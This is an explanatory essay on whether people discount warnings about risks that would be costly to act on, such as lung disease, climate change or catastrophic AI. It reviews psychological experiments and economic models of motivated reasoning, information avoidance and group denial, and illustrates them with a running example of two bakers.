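# Motivated reasoning about risks that would be costly to act on

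## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Motivated reasoning is thinking influenced by the conclusion a person wants to reach as well as by the evidence. Psychologists have found signs of it in judgments about ability, health and politics. One possible motive is to avoid sacrifice. Accepting that a disaster is likely can oblige a person to spend money, give up a pleasure, change jobs or join a cause, and that prospect may make the warning harder to believe. This could affect how people judge warnings about illness, climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and catastrophic AI risk, which is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

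Suppose two bakers, Marta and Owen, have worked side by side for twenty years and get the same letter from a clinic. It says that flour dust has begun to damage their lungs and that each has a 30% chance of serious disease within ten years. Marta can remove the danger by taking a daily pill. Owen is allergic to the drug and can get the same protection only by leaving the trade. The claim is that Owen will find the letter less convincing than Marta does. The implied cost of believing that a risk is real is what a person would then have to do, give up or feel obliged to do. In this case it is close to nothing for Marta, while Owen would lose his career.

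The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew a similar comparison in *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014). A patient who faces a year of gruelling treatment might question the diagnosis and ask for a second opinion, while a patient who can take a pill might just take it. But someone can sensibly want a second opinion before a gruelling year without thinking the first doctor any less likely to be right. For the claim to hold, Owen has to put the probability lower than Marta does on the same evidence, not just be more cautious.

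### Motivated reasoning and its limits

Most later work starts from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Experimenters create accuracy goals by raising the stakes of a mistake, for instance by telling people that they will have to justify their judgments to others. People then rely less on first impressions and stereotypes. The instruction works only if people receive it before the evidence, which suggests that it changes how they take the evidence in. People with accuracy goals can still make mistakes, because they may carefully apply a bad rule.

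Kunda argues that directional goals work through memory. Owen remembers the old bakers who breathed easily at eighty and wonders whether the clinic mixed up its samples, but he does not search his memory for colleagues who retired ill. Each of his thoughts may be true, and he does not notice that a different wish would have brought different ones to mind. He still cannot believe whatever he likes. He has to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, so he reaches the conclusion he wants "only to the extent that reason permits". In one of the experiments Kunda reviewed, researchers persuaded extraverts that introversion was beneficial. The extraverts then rated themselves as less extraverted, but still far more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. In another, readers with a motive to reject a study on caffeine and disease rated its methods as weaker than other readers did,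 yet they still distinguished its strengths from its weaknesses.

If the burden of acting on a risk does distort belief in it, people should usually lower their estimate, say from 30% to 20%, and seldom deny the risk outright. The drop should also be larger when the evidence is open to interpretation, as with a forecast of an event that has never happened, than when it is much clearer, as with a blood test. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that the bias seems most common when information is ambiguous, and that people may give up a preferred view once enough evidence accumulates against it.

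One difficulty for the claim is that having a lot to lose plausibly strengthens a person's accuracy goals as well as their directional goals. Hutmacher and colleagues think that both can be strong at once. A baker deciding whether to abandon his living has a strong reason to estimate the risk correctly. Kunda discussed experiments in which people read arguments for policies they disliked, such as higher college tuition. Those who expected the policy to affect them paid closer attention to the quality of the arguments, and strong arguments persuaded them more than they persuaded people with nothing at stake. Kunda did not accept this as proof of unbiased thinking, because the experiments had no comparison group that wanted the opposite conclusion. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a higher personal stake always makes a belief less accurate.

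### Five responses to an unwelcome warning

People use the word "denial" for at least five ways Owen might respond to his letter. He might decide that the chance of disease is nearer 10% than 30%. He might accept the 30% but decide that the disease is milder than the clinic says. Kunda gives the similar example of people who play down the seriousness of early signs of skin cancer. In both cases, Owen's belief about the hazard has moved away from the evidence. The other three responses need not involve a distorted belief.

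Owen could leave the letter unopened. Information avoidance means choosing not to learn something that would be easy to find out. In *Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance*, Howell and Shepperd propose that people do this partly because the information might oblige them to do something they do not want to do, which threatens their sense of autonomy. For *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation*, the two psychologists had people complete an online risk calculator for a fictitious disease and then choose whether to see the result. People typically refuse more often when the result might oblige them to do something unwelcome. Leaving the letter unopened does not change Owen's estimate, but if he keeps avoiding bad news, he will later be judging from a skewed set of facts, even if he judges them fairly. Avoidance is also closely related to biased judgment. In a summary of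 research on the subject, Carnegie Mellon University points out that people who cannot ignore information still have a lot of latitude in how they interpret it.

Owen might also believe every word and go on baking, which is the response observers most easily mistake for disbelief. Marta gives up so little by taking her pill that she should take it even if the chance of disease were 1%. Owen may reasonably think that a 30% chance does not justify losing his income. The probability of harm above which acting is worthwhile is a person's decision threshold, and his is much higher than hers. People also fail to act for reasons unrelated to what they would give up. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) name two, which are that the threat seems distant or personally irrelevant and that people doubt anything they do has an impact.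 That doubt is about efficacy, meaning how far a person believes that an action would work and that they could carry it out. It is weak evidence of whether they think the climate is warming.

Finally, Owen might tell his employer that the letter is nonsense while privately believing the letter. Kunda took this possibility seriously for some of the evidence in the review, because people who report memories that fit a flattering self-image may only want to be seen that way. Unless people have some reason to be frank, researchers can't use a questionnaire to tell public denial from sincere doubt.

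### Separating cost from fear and from loyalty

If Owen does put the chance at 20%, his career may still have nothing to do with it. He may just be frightened of lung disease, in which case Marta has the same motive. Howell and Shepperd start from this distinction. People who avoid information mostly say that they are afraid, but they may fear how the news would make them feel, what it would make them think, or what it would make them do, and only the last of these is implied cost.

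Kunda's best-known experiment shows how hard it is to distinguish the wish not to have been harmed from the wish not to give up a habit. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the health risks as serious. Men presumably held much the same beliefs about caffeine beforehand, so prior belief alone can't easily explain the result. It is good evidence that some wish influenced the women's judgments, but it doesn't show which one. The heavy consumers had reason to fear that they had already harmed themselves, and they also had a habit to give up. Either motive could also explain why the difference appeared only for serious risks, since a trivial risk gives people little reason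 to fear harm or to quit caffeine.

An experiment by Sanitioso and Kunda, also in the review, better isolates the burden of acting, though it involved no hazard. People had to say how many athletic competitions they would want to watch before predicting the athletes' ranking at the end of the season. Only those who expected watching to take a lot of effort judged that several competitions together predict final scores better than one does. This conclusion was convenient for people facing hard work, because if accuracy climbs steeply with each extra competition, a few are enough. Nobody had anything to fear, and no group had a position on the matter. Kunda cautioned, however, that the expected effort may have made people think harder rather than more wishfully.

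Solution aversion is a broader idea than implied cost. It means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy. The term comes from Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, who tested the idea in studies on environmental science and crime and contrasted it with aversion to the problem itself. Campbell's 2018 blog post, also titled *Solution Aversion*, applied it to private troubles with health and money as well. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014) described the term as a new name for an old phenomenon, which is fair, since Kunda's directional goals already cover it. But a person can dislike a remedy that would cost them nothing, or detest a carbon tax on principle while expecting to pay almost none of it. Owen doesn't object in principle to bakers changing trades, but he can't afford to do so himself. Evidence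 that people doubt problems with ideologically unwelcome remedies is therefore only indirect evidence about personal sacrifice.

Loyalty to a group is another separate motive. Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026), in *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, treat accuracy and staying connected to valued people and groups as the two most prominent goals behind opinions on climate change. A voter loyal to a party may reject a warning because the party rejects it, without considering what a remedy would cost. Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion was about personal ideology and not party membership. In a country where ideology and party line up closely, a researcher has to measure both to support that claim.

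Even cost and identity are hard to separate. Hutmacher and colleagues list material rewards, saving effort and enjoyment among the possible triggers of motivated reasoning, but they also discuss the suspicion that these matter only when they affect a person's sense of who they are. If Owen left the bakery, he would lose his wages and also stop being a baker. For most purposes, both losses count as part of the implied cost. Anyone hoping to reduce the effect would need to distinguish them, because compensation can replace his wages but not his identity as a baker.

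### The ideal test

The cleanest test would give people the same evidence of a risk, vary only the cost of acting on it, and ask how likely they think the harm is. Campbell points out in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) that a proposed remedy should not logically affect belief in the problem. Someone who judges by the evidence alone would therefore give the same probability whatever the cost. The claim predicts that the stated probability falls as the cost rises.

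That rule has an exception when the remedy is itself evidence about the risk, and an experimenter must design around it. Doctors do not prescribe a gruelling year of treatment for a trivial complaint, so a patient who hears of a drastic treatment may sensibly infer a grave illness and raise p. If Marta and Owen both knew that a coin toss had decided who could have the pill, neither could learn anything about their lungs from the outcome. Random assignment also deals with prior belief, the main rival explanation in this field. Hutmacher and colleagues describe how people's wishes and existing beliefs tend to agree, so either could explain why they reject unwelcome evidence. With a coin toss, both groups have the same beliefs, on average, before they learn how burdensome the remedy is.

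The two remedies would have to work equally well. If the costly one were less effective, the group offered it would also have more reason to fear the disease. The researcher would ask about likelihood and severity separately, and in private. Paying people for accurate answers would discourage them from denying what they privately believe, but it can also reduce motivated reasoning itself by giving them a reason to be accurate. If a gap between the groups vanished under payment, the researcher could not tell whether people had only pretended to doubt the risk or whether payment had reduced their motivated reasoning.

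It would also help to use a hazard with a known probability, because a gap between two estimates doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose the true probability is 30%. If Marta says 30% and Owen says 20%, Owen has underestimated the risk. If Marta says 40% and Owen says 30%, Owen is right and Marta has overestimated it, perhaps because the easy remedy made her more willing to believe the risk was high. For climate change, nuclear war or AI, there is no agreed probability to compare estimates with.

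### What each kind of study can show

Researchers can't randomly assign whose career would suffer from acting on a risk, so the available evidence only approximates that experiment. The closest approximations are laboratory experiments that randomly assign what participants would have to give up to act on a risk. However, the hazards are often invented, and the sacrifices are small compared with losing a livelihood. An effect in the laboratory shows that having something to lose can bias people's beliefs about a risk, but not whether larger sacrifices would increase that bias or make people more careful.

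Survey experiments pair one description of a real hazard with different remedies. They can reach thousands of people, but reading about a policy requires no sacrifice, so they bear more directly on solution aversion than on the effect of personal sacrifice. Campbell and Kay's experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, according to Duke University. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans in a registered report, a study whose design and analysis a journal accepts before the researchers collect the data. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. An experiment with fewer than 200 people will usually fail to detect a change that small, and if it does detect one, its estimate will tend to be too large.

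Field studies deal with sacrifices that people really face, but they make it hard to isolate the effect of those sacrifices. Campbell illustrated the problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic in Scientific American's *Why Some People Resist Advice on How to Behave in the Pandemic*. An academic couple in a well-stocked cabin could enjoy social distancing, while poor, elderly or outgoing people elsewhere found the same advice miserable to follow. The sacrifice differed enormously between them, but so did their income, age and surroundings, any of which might affect how people judge a disease.

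Opinion surveys can establish whether people with more to lose doubt a risk more, but not why. Kunda cites an early finding that the US Surgeon General's report on smoking persuaded smokers less than non-smokers, and notes that the smokers may have thought smoking safer before they read it. Some might even have smoked because they believed this. It is similarly unclear whether people who chose a career in an industry that others consider dangerous began to doubt the danger before or after they joined.

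Interviews and first-person accounts provide information missing from quantitative data, including what people felt they would have to give up and whether they avoided the subject. They are weak evidence of cause because, according to Kunda's theory, people do not realise that their goals have biased their search for reasons. People could be sincere but wrong when they say that fear for their job never influenced their view, or when they look back and say that it did. A formal model can show that resisting a truth with unwelcome consequences would make sense under stated assumptions, but data are needed to show that anyone does it.

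## Theories of why a costly truth might be resisted

### Cognitive dissonance

The psychologist Leon Festinger argued in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and that they try to get rid of it. Suppose Owen, who works in a bakery, learns from a clinic that flour dust is damaging his lungs, but still goes to work in it every morning. He could end the conflict by leaving the bakery, but it is much easier to decide that the clinic has exaggerated.

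*Crime and Punishment Again* (Dickens, 1986) describes experiments in which researchers told children not to play with a very desirable toy, threatening some with severe punishment and others with mild. Weeks later the researchers put the children back in the room with the toy and lifted the threat. The children who had faced the severe threat were more likely to play with it. The severe threat had been reason enough to leave the toy alone, but the children who had faced the mild one apparently needed a further reason, and had persuaded themselves that the toy wasn't very desirable after all.

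Dickens, an economist, built a model of crime on the same idea, in which harsher punishment can lead to more crime. In his example, a crime is worth 50 units to the offender, the usual chance of getting caught is 10%, and people feel uneasy about staying honest unless honesty leaves them at least 100 units better off than crime. With a punishment of just over 1,043 units, honesty leaves them only about 54 units better off, so they ease their discomfort by telling themselves that crime is worth very little. When a good opportunity comes along later, only 4% take it. With a punishment of 1,500 units, honesty already leaves them 100 units better off, so they keep their accurate view of what crime is worth, and about a third take the opportunity.

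If this is right, people distort their beliefs most when their conduct is hard to justify, which complicates the claim about implied cost. Suppose leaving the bakery would bankrupt Owen. He then has an excellent reason to stay, so he can admit that the dust is dangerous. If leaving would mean only a moderate pay cut, staying is harder to justify. Belief in a risk might therefore be weakest among people who face a moderate sacrifice, and stronger among those who face a small or ruinous one.

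Dickens had already applied dissonance to physical danger in a 1982 paper with George Akerlof. In that paper, as FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) recounts, workers take hazardous jobs for the higher pay and then have to live with the fear. A worker who decides the job is safe feels better but takes fewer precautions, so he adopts the belief only if the relief is worth more to him than the added chance of an accident. The belief does the most harm later, when good safety equipment goes on sale and a worker who has spent years thinking of the job as safe sees no point in buying it. Yang (2025) describes such workers as gradually becoming desensitised to danger and caring less about safety regulations.

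The model assumes that people foresee how they will react to dissonance and how their new beliefs will affect what they do later. Dickens admitted that so much foresight fits awkwardly with an unconscious process. But he argued that people can still take consequences into account when they decide unconsciously, and that the assumption makes the model easier to explain.

Workers in hazardous industries do not wholly deny the danger. In an article for Econlib, the economist W. Kip Viscusi describes a survey of 496 workers. In industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, 24% of workers considered their jobs dangerous. In industries with forty or more, such as logging, all of them did. Workers who call their jobs dangerous can still underestimate their chance of injury.

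Later models are clearer about when beliefs change. In Kovach's (2015) model, people give too much weight to the possibilities in which their past actions turn out well. For Owen, who has spent twenty years at the oven, those are the possibilities in which the dust is harmless. In *Priors and Desires*, people adjust their beliefs to suit their present choice. Someone who decides on a picnic grows more optimistic about the weather, while someone who stays at home has no reason to. Under both models, people in a dangerous trade should grow more doubtful of the danger after they commit to it.

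### Beliefs chosen for comfort

Other economists start from anticipatory emotion, the dread or hope people feel now about what may happen later. Someone who expects a good future enjoys it in advance, so optimism is pleasant even when it is mistaken. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) asked what people would believe if they balanced this pleasure against the worse decisions that optimism causes. People would typically choose to be a little too optimistic, because the comfort gained from a small bias outweighs the slightly worse results.

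A small bias can be worthwhile because choices close to the best one are usually almost as good. Suppose Owen is saving in case he falls ill. If he puts the risk at 28% when it is really 30%, he saves slightly too little and is hardly any worse off, but he worries less every day. Doubling the error roughly doubles the comfort and quadruples the loss, so a large bias soon does more harm than good.

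Leaving the trade is different because Owen can't partly leave. If his decision threshold is 25%, he leaves at any risk above that. Lowering his estimate from 30% to 28% does him no harm because he still leaves, but lowering it to 24% makes him stay and lose everything that leaving would have saved. Someone whose honest estimate is far from the threshold can therefore distort it slightly without harm.

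Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, object that many models of this type imply that anyone who avoids information when expecting bad news must also avoid it when expecting good news. But investors check their portfolios more often on days when the market has risen. In their own theory, news draws attention to a subject, and people would rather not pay attention to subjects they feel bad about. The theory does not assume that people can choose what to believe. In one of their experiments, people were more eager to see their test results when they expected good news. On this account, Owen might leave the letter unopened just to keep his mind off his lungs.

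In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) treat beliefs as goods that people produce, enjoy and protect. People value beliefs that comfort them or keep them motivated, and they trade some accuracy for these benefits, usually without noticing. They may avoid evidence, fail to update on it, or create their own. For example, a baker exposed to flour dust might volunteer for extra shifts and take getting through them as proof that his lungs are fine.

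This account comes closest to implied cost when it deals with assets that are hard to sell, such as specialised skills. Owen's skills would lose most of their value if he had to stop baking. Bénabou and Tirole predict that the more he has already invested, the more tempted he will be to deny the danger, and that once he has denied it he will invest more, perhaps by buying a share in the bakery.

Babcock and colleagues had pairs of people read the same file on a traffic accident and bargain over it as plaintiff and defendant. They also paid participants for accurately predicting how the judge had ruled. The two sides' predictions differed widely when people knew their roles before reading the file, and much less when they learned them afterwards. Since inaccuracy cost them money, participants were probably not just posturing. The result fits Kunda's view that goals affect how people take in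 evidence, though nobody in the experiment faced a danger.

Bénabou and Tirole also give a reason to doubt that high stakes always produce denial. People distort their beliefs most easily when being wrong does them little harm. Owen damages his own lungs if he is wrong about the dust, whereas a voter who is wrong about climate policy suffers almost no harm from the mistake, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. Bénabou and Tirole add that political convictions affect how people appear to others and to themselves, so the personal consequences of a mistaken one are not always trivial.

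### Adding the cost of acting

In most of these theories people resist the truth because it is unpleasant to think about. A small model can add what the truth would oblige them to do. Suppose that accepting a risk brings dread, D, and then the smaller of two burdens. A person can act, at a cost C minus whatever benefit B the action brings them, or can do nothing and feel guilt, G. Denial takes effort, K, because the person has to explain the evidence away. Denial pays when

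D + min(C − B, G) > K.

Let D = 2, G = 4 and K = 1. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | C | B | C − B | Smaller burden | Dread plus burden | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal risk, cheap remedy | 5 | 10 | −5 | −5 | −3 | Accept |
| Personal risk, costly remedy | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Deny |
| Personal risk, very costly remedy | 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 | Deny |
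| Shared risk | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 6 | Deny |

When acting costs 5, it leaves the person 5 better off, which more than makes up for the dread. When acting costs 12, the person is better off denying the risk, even though the evidence is the same. Denial becomes the better option once the cost rises above 9.

Increases in cost beyond 14 make no difference. Above that level, feeling guilty is easier to bear than acting, so a person who believed in the risk would do nothing and feel guilty, whether acting cost 20 or 200. The model therefore predicts that denial rises with cost and then levels off, whereas dissonance theory suggests that it might fall again. A study that compared large sacrifices with enormous ones could find no difference in denial even if cost mattered a great deal at lower levels.

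This result depends on guilt. If G = 0, a person can accept the risk and ignore it, so the sacrifice involved in acting gives them no reason to deny it. Only dread still could. The prospect of sacrifice can distort belief only in people who feel that knowing about a danger obliges them to do something. For example, someone who can comfortably say "yes, it will probably happen, and no, I'm not giving up my car" has no need to dispute the forecast.

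With a shared risk such as climate change, B is close to zero, because one person's sacrifice barely changes what happens to them. Denial is then the better option when acting costs 5, and with these numbers it would be better even if acting were free, because the dread alone exceeds the effort of denial. Raising K to 3 shows the effect of cost separately. A person then denies the shared risk once acting costs more than 1, but the personal risk only once acting costs more than 11. Denial should therefore be more likely where one person's action changes little. To confirm this, a researcher would have to measure belief and not just inaction.

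Belief in a risk should recover when a cheap, effective remedy appears. If Owen could buy a mask for 2 that gave him the full benefit of 10, he would no longer have a reason to argue with the clinic. A useless mask at the same price would leave him with the dread and a wasted 2, so he would still be better off denying the risk. Akerlof and Dickens would be less hopeful even about the effective mask, because the workers in their model ignore new safety equipment once they have come to believe the job is safe. An experiment on people who have only just heard of a risk would not show this effect.

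The effort of denial probably depends on the evidence. In *Wishful Thinking*, another model in which people choose their beliefs, a belief is harder to hold the more clearly the evidence contradicts it. In the example above, dread and guilt add up to at most 6, so if K were 7, as it might be after a clear blood test, nobody would deny the risk, whatever the price. The model also simplifies by treating belief as all or nothing, whereas Kunda's evidence points to people lowering their estimates of the risk.

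### When denial spreads through a group

People are also affected by what their colleagues believe. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group working on a joint project, in which every member receives the same news about the project. After bad news, each member can accept it and stop putting in effort, or deny it and carry on. Those who deny it feel more hopeful until the results arrive, but they waste effort. Nobody has private information, so members have no reason to treat a colleague's confidence as evidence, unlike in ordinary herding, where people follow others who may know something they don't.

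Whether denial spreads through a group depends on how the deniers' behaviour affects everyone else. In a team that is probably going to lose, players who refuse to believe it keep trying, and their effort helps the others. This makes the bad news a little less bad and so easier for a realist to accept, which limits denial. In a bank full of failing mortgages, colleagues who ignore the warnings buy more mortgages. Each purchase makes the realist's future worse, so he is more tempted to look away too. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle, and its perverse consequence is that denial spreads when it is harmful and dies down when it is useful.

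Bénabou derived a condition under which the same group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial:

(1 − q)(θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − α)(−θ<sub>L</sub>).

Here q is the initial chance that the project is sound, θ<sub>H</sub> and θ<sub>L</sub> are its values in the good and bad cases, and 1 − α is the weight of other people's actions in each member's payoff. Suppose the project is worth 10 if it is sound and −10 if it isn't, and everyone starts out 90% confident. The left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the condition holds if other people's actions have a weight of more than a fifth. If everyone started out only 60% confident, that weight would have to exceed four fifths. Contagious denial is therefore most likely when disaster seems improbable and members' payoffs depend heavily on one another's actions. Even then, it occurs only if members' sensitivity to hope and dread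 falls within a certain range.

Worse news can push such a group toward either realism or denial. It makes a wrong decision more harmful, which can shock people out of denial. But it also increases the damage that deluded colleagues will do, which gives a realist more to dread. Bénabou finds that the second effect can outweigh the first when members depend heavily on one another or began with high confidence, and a group that had been realistic may then turn to denial.

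In a hierarchy, attitudes spread downwards. A worker can lose his job because his manager ignored a warning, but the manager loses little if the worker ignores one. The manager's way of handling bad news therefore largely determines the worker's. Workers who can't leave are especially exposed. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock. Most never moved the money, though they could have done so at nearly any point.

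Some evidence on the 2008 financial crisis also fits the model. Bénabou cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that managers in the mortgage securitisation business were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the boom than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. People who privately expected a crash would be unlikely to have bought, so this is evidence that people with a lot to lose were sincerely optimistic. However, they may have been optimists before they entered the business.

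Bénabou shows that when denial does damage, a group would do better on average if it could commit itself in advance to facing bad news. It can do this by protecting whistle-blowers or appointing a devil's advocate. The group has to set up these measures early, because once the bad news arrives, everyone may prefer not to hear it.

Bénabou mentions global warming as a problem that one person can do little about and cannot easily escape, but the model is mainly about dread. In it, a member who accepts the truth gives up hopeful expectations and stops working on the project, and he does not have to join a cause or pay for a remedy.

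### Voters and politicians

*Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (Denter, 2025) applies anticipatory emotion to elections. In its model, climate change is either mild or severe. Two politicians who care only about winning know which it is, and each proposes either a weak policy or a strong one. Voters receive imperfect signals and treat each one as more or less informative than it is, depending on which makes the future look better, though they can't turn bad news into good news.

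If climate change is mild, a strong policy is a waste and costs voters 1. If it is severe, they lose Δ even under the strong policy, and a further β under the weak one. The outcome depends on whether Δ is greater than 1. When Δ = 0.5, a voter who expects the strong policy loses 1 if climate change is mild and only 0.5 if it is severe, so she finds "severe" the more comfortable belief and is happy to trust a signal that supports it. When Δ = 3, severe climate change is worse for voters under either policy, so they dismiss every bad signal as noise and treat any good one as proof. A majority then prefers the weak policy, and both politicians offer it even when they know that climate change is severe.

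A small Δ does not guarantee a good result, because voters must also trust the government to fit its policy to the facts. If they expect the weak policy regardless, it is again comfortable to believe that climate change is mild, and their expectation becomes self-fulfilling. With a large Δ, the efficient outcome, in which politicians choose the right policy for the circumstances, is impossible. Denter concludes that campaigners who portray climate change as catastrophic may lead voters to ignore the evidence for it.

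That conclusion depends on a strange motive: in the efficient outcome, voters are willing to believe that climate change is severe partly because they would hate to have paid for a policy they didn't need. The word "catastrophic" also covers any unavoidable loss bigger than the cost of an unnecessary policy, so a fairly restrained account of climate change might qualify. This isn't a model of implied cost in the usual sense, because the price of the strong policy counts separately only when the policy turns out to be unnecessary, and dread accounts for most of the result.

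In the basic version of Denter's model, voters can distort their beliefs without penalty. Denter also considers voters who face a larger penalty the further they distort a signal. In that case, politicians still fail to act only if the penalty is small enough. These voters discount moderately bad news the most and take overwhelming news almost at face value, as one would expect from Kunda's account.

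Denter's data are thin. Across 19 countries, each extra point of trust in government went with about half a point more on an index of climate performance, both measured out of 100. This is only a correlation, and it concerns trust rather than rhetoric. On rhetoric, Denter notes that Americans searched more often for terms such as "climate emergency" from about 2019. The share of Americans who said they cared a great deal about climate change rose from 36% in 2016 to 44% in 2018, then fell to 37% in 2023. Those years included a pandemic and a surge in prices, either of which could have made climate change a lower priority for people.

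### Learning not to look

In the economists' models, people weigh comfort against accuracy, even if nobody does it consciously. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests a cruder mechanism in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, part of which he labels as speculation. Reinforcement learning means doing more of whatever turned out better than expected and less of whatever turned out worse. This works well for plans, since someone mauled by lions on a trip to lion country should become less inclined to go there.

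Learning from pleasure and pain would work very badly for eyesight. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual system that learned this way would stop recognising lions. Alexander infers that the brain keeps this kind of learning away from perception. But some activities fall between action and perception, such as turning one's head to check whether a yellow blob is a lion, or opening a budgeting program when one is probably behind on one's taxes. He speculates that the brain handles an unfamiliar task like taxes partly with circuits that learn from pleasure and pain. This learning could not make a person believe that the taxes were done, but it could lead the person to avoid checking. It might also affect which political news people read and how far they change their minds because of it.

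Alexander cites no experiments and asks readers whether any research exists, but his proposal differs from the economists' models in a testable way. If avoidance is a trained habit, Owen would have to feel bad after thinking about the letter, probably several times, before he began to avoid the subject. In the worked model above, he could resist the letter on first reading because of a sacrifice he has not yet had to make.

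## Explanations that need no bias from cost

Someone who turns down a costly precaution may have judged the risk accurately. Costs ought to affect what people do, and some philosophers think they ought also to affect what people accept as true. People also reject a warning because they started from different beliefs, distrust whoever issued it, side with a group that rejects it, or find it useful to pretend they don't believe it. Any of these can look to an observer like bias caused by the cost of acting on the risk.

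### When acting is worth the cost

Let p be the probability a person gives to some harm, L the size of the loss, C the cost of acting, and e the share of the loss that acting would prevent. Someone who does nothing expects to lose pL. Someone who acts pays C for certain and still expects to lose the part that acting can't prevent, p(1 − e)L. Acting is better when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL,

which simplifies to C < peL. The decision threshold is therefore

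p* = C/(eL).

Suppose the loss is 1,000 and acting prevents half of it. If acting costs 10, the threshold is 10/500, or 0.02. If it costs 100, the threshold is 0.2. A woman who puts the probability at 0.05 expects acting to save her 25, so without any change in her belief, she is right to pay 10 but not 100.

The formula comes from the usual rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value, which *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) illustrates with a frozen lake. A skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break should go out on it, if an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad. A gambler can show how confident he is by the odds he offers, but the skater can only go out or stay off, so his choice reveals only which side of the threshold he is on. Likewise, a researcher can infer from a refusal to pay 100 that p is below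 0.2. She can't tell whether p was 0.05 all along or whether the person was biased, and lowered it from 0.25 to 0.15 because they disliked the price.

Money can be a misleading measure of C. Jeffrey pointed out that a man of moderate means might accept a $1 bet at even odds but refuse a $1,000 one, even if he is equally sure of winning both. Owen, the baker who can protect his lungs only by leaving his trade, would lose more than his wages. A researcher who counted only the wages would set Owen's threshold too low and could mistake a sensible refusal to leave for denial.

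Efficacy matters as much as cost. If the action that costs 10 prevented only 1% of the loss, it would make sense only for someone certain of disaster. If it prevented half a percent, the threshold would be 2, which is higher than any probability can be. The same problem arises with climate change, which one person's sacrifice barely affects. But if someone counts everyone's losses and not just their own, L is much larger and the threshold may fall below 1. Two people who agree about the forecast and the cost can therefore disagree about whether to act because one cares more about strangers.

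### How much evidence to demand

Many surveys ask whether people accept that a risk is real, not how probable they think it is. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the consequences of a mistake properly affect the answer. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

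Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas traces the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel and applies it to animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Scientists running these studies must choose how large a difference in cancer rates between dosed and undosed animals will count as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment can reduce both errors, so the scientists have to consider which error would do more harm.

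Owen could reason in the same way about the clinic's letter. If he wrongly accepts it, he gives up his career for nothing, whereas his colleague Marta would only waste some pills. He may reasonably want more evidence than she does before he says "yes, my lungs are in danger". But wrongly rejecting the letter would also harm him. In the example above, acting needlessly loses 100, while failing to act on a real danger saves 100 but loses 500, a net loss of 400. Someone weighing those two mistakes should accept the risk once its probability passes 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, the same decision threshold as before. If accepting a risk means being ready to act on it, answering "no" to a survey question is as ambiguous as refusing to pay.

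Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and leave other people to decide whether to accept a hypothesis. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be high enough to justify injecting a monkey but not a child. A scientist who only accepted or rejected the batch would let down either the vet or the doctor. Jeffrey's reply also suggests that researchers can study implied cost by asking people for a probability.

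Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that anyone who says a probability is 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.3, and so still has to make a value judgment. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept hypotheses of that kind either, though he conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks simply list Maxwell's equations as laws. Douglas raises the more practical problem that scientists have to decide which methods to trust and how to classify doubtful data long before they have a probability to report, and outsiders who never see those choices can't correct for them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

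According to Douglas, however, values can affect how much evidence a person demands but have no direct place in the argument for what is true. Owen can ask for a second scan because he would lose everything if the clinic is wrong, but that potential loss is no reason to conclude that the clinic is probably wrong.

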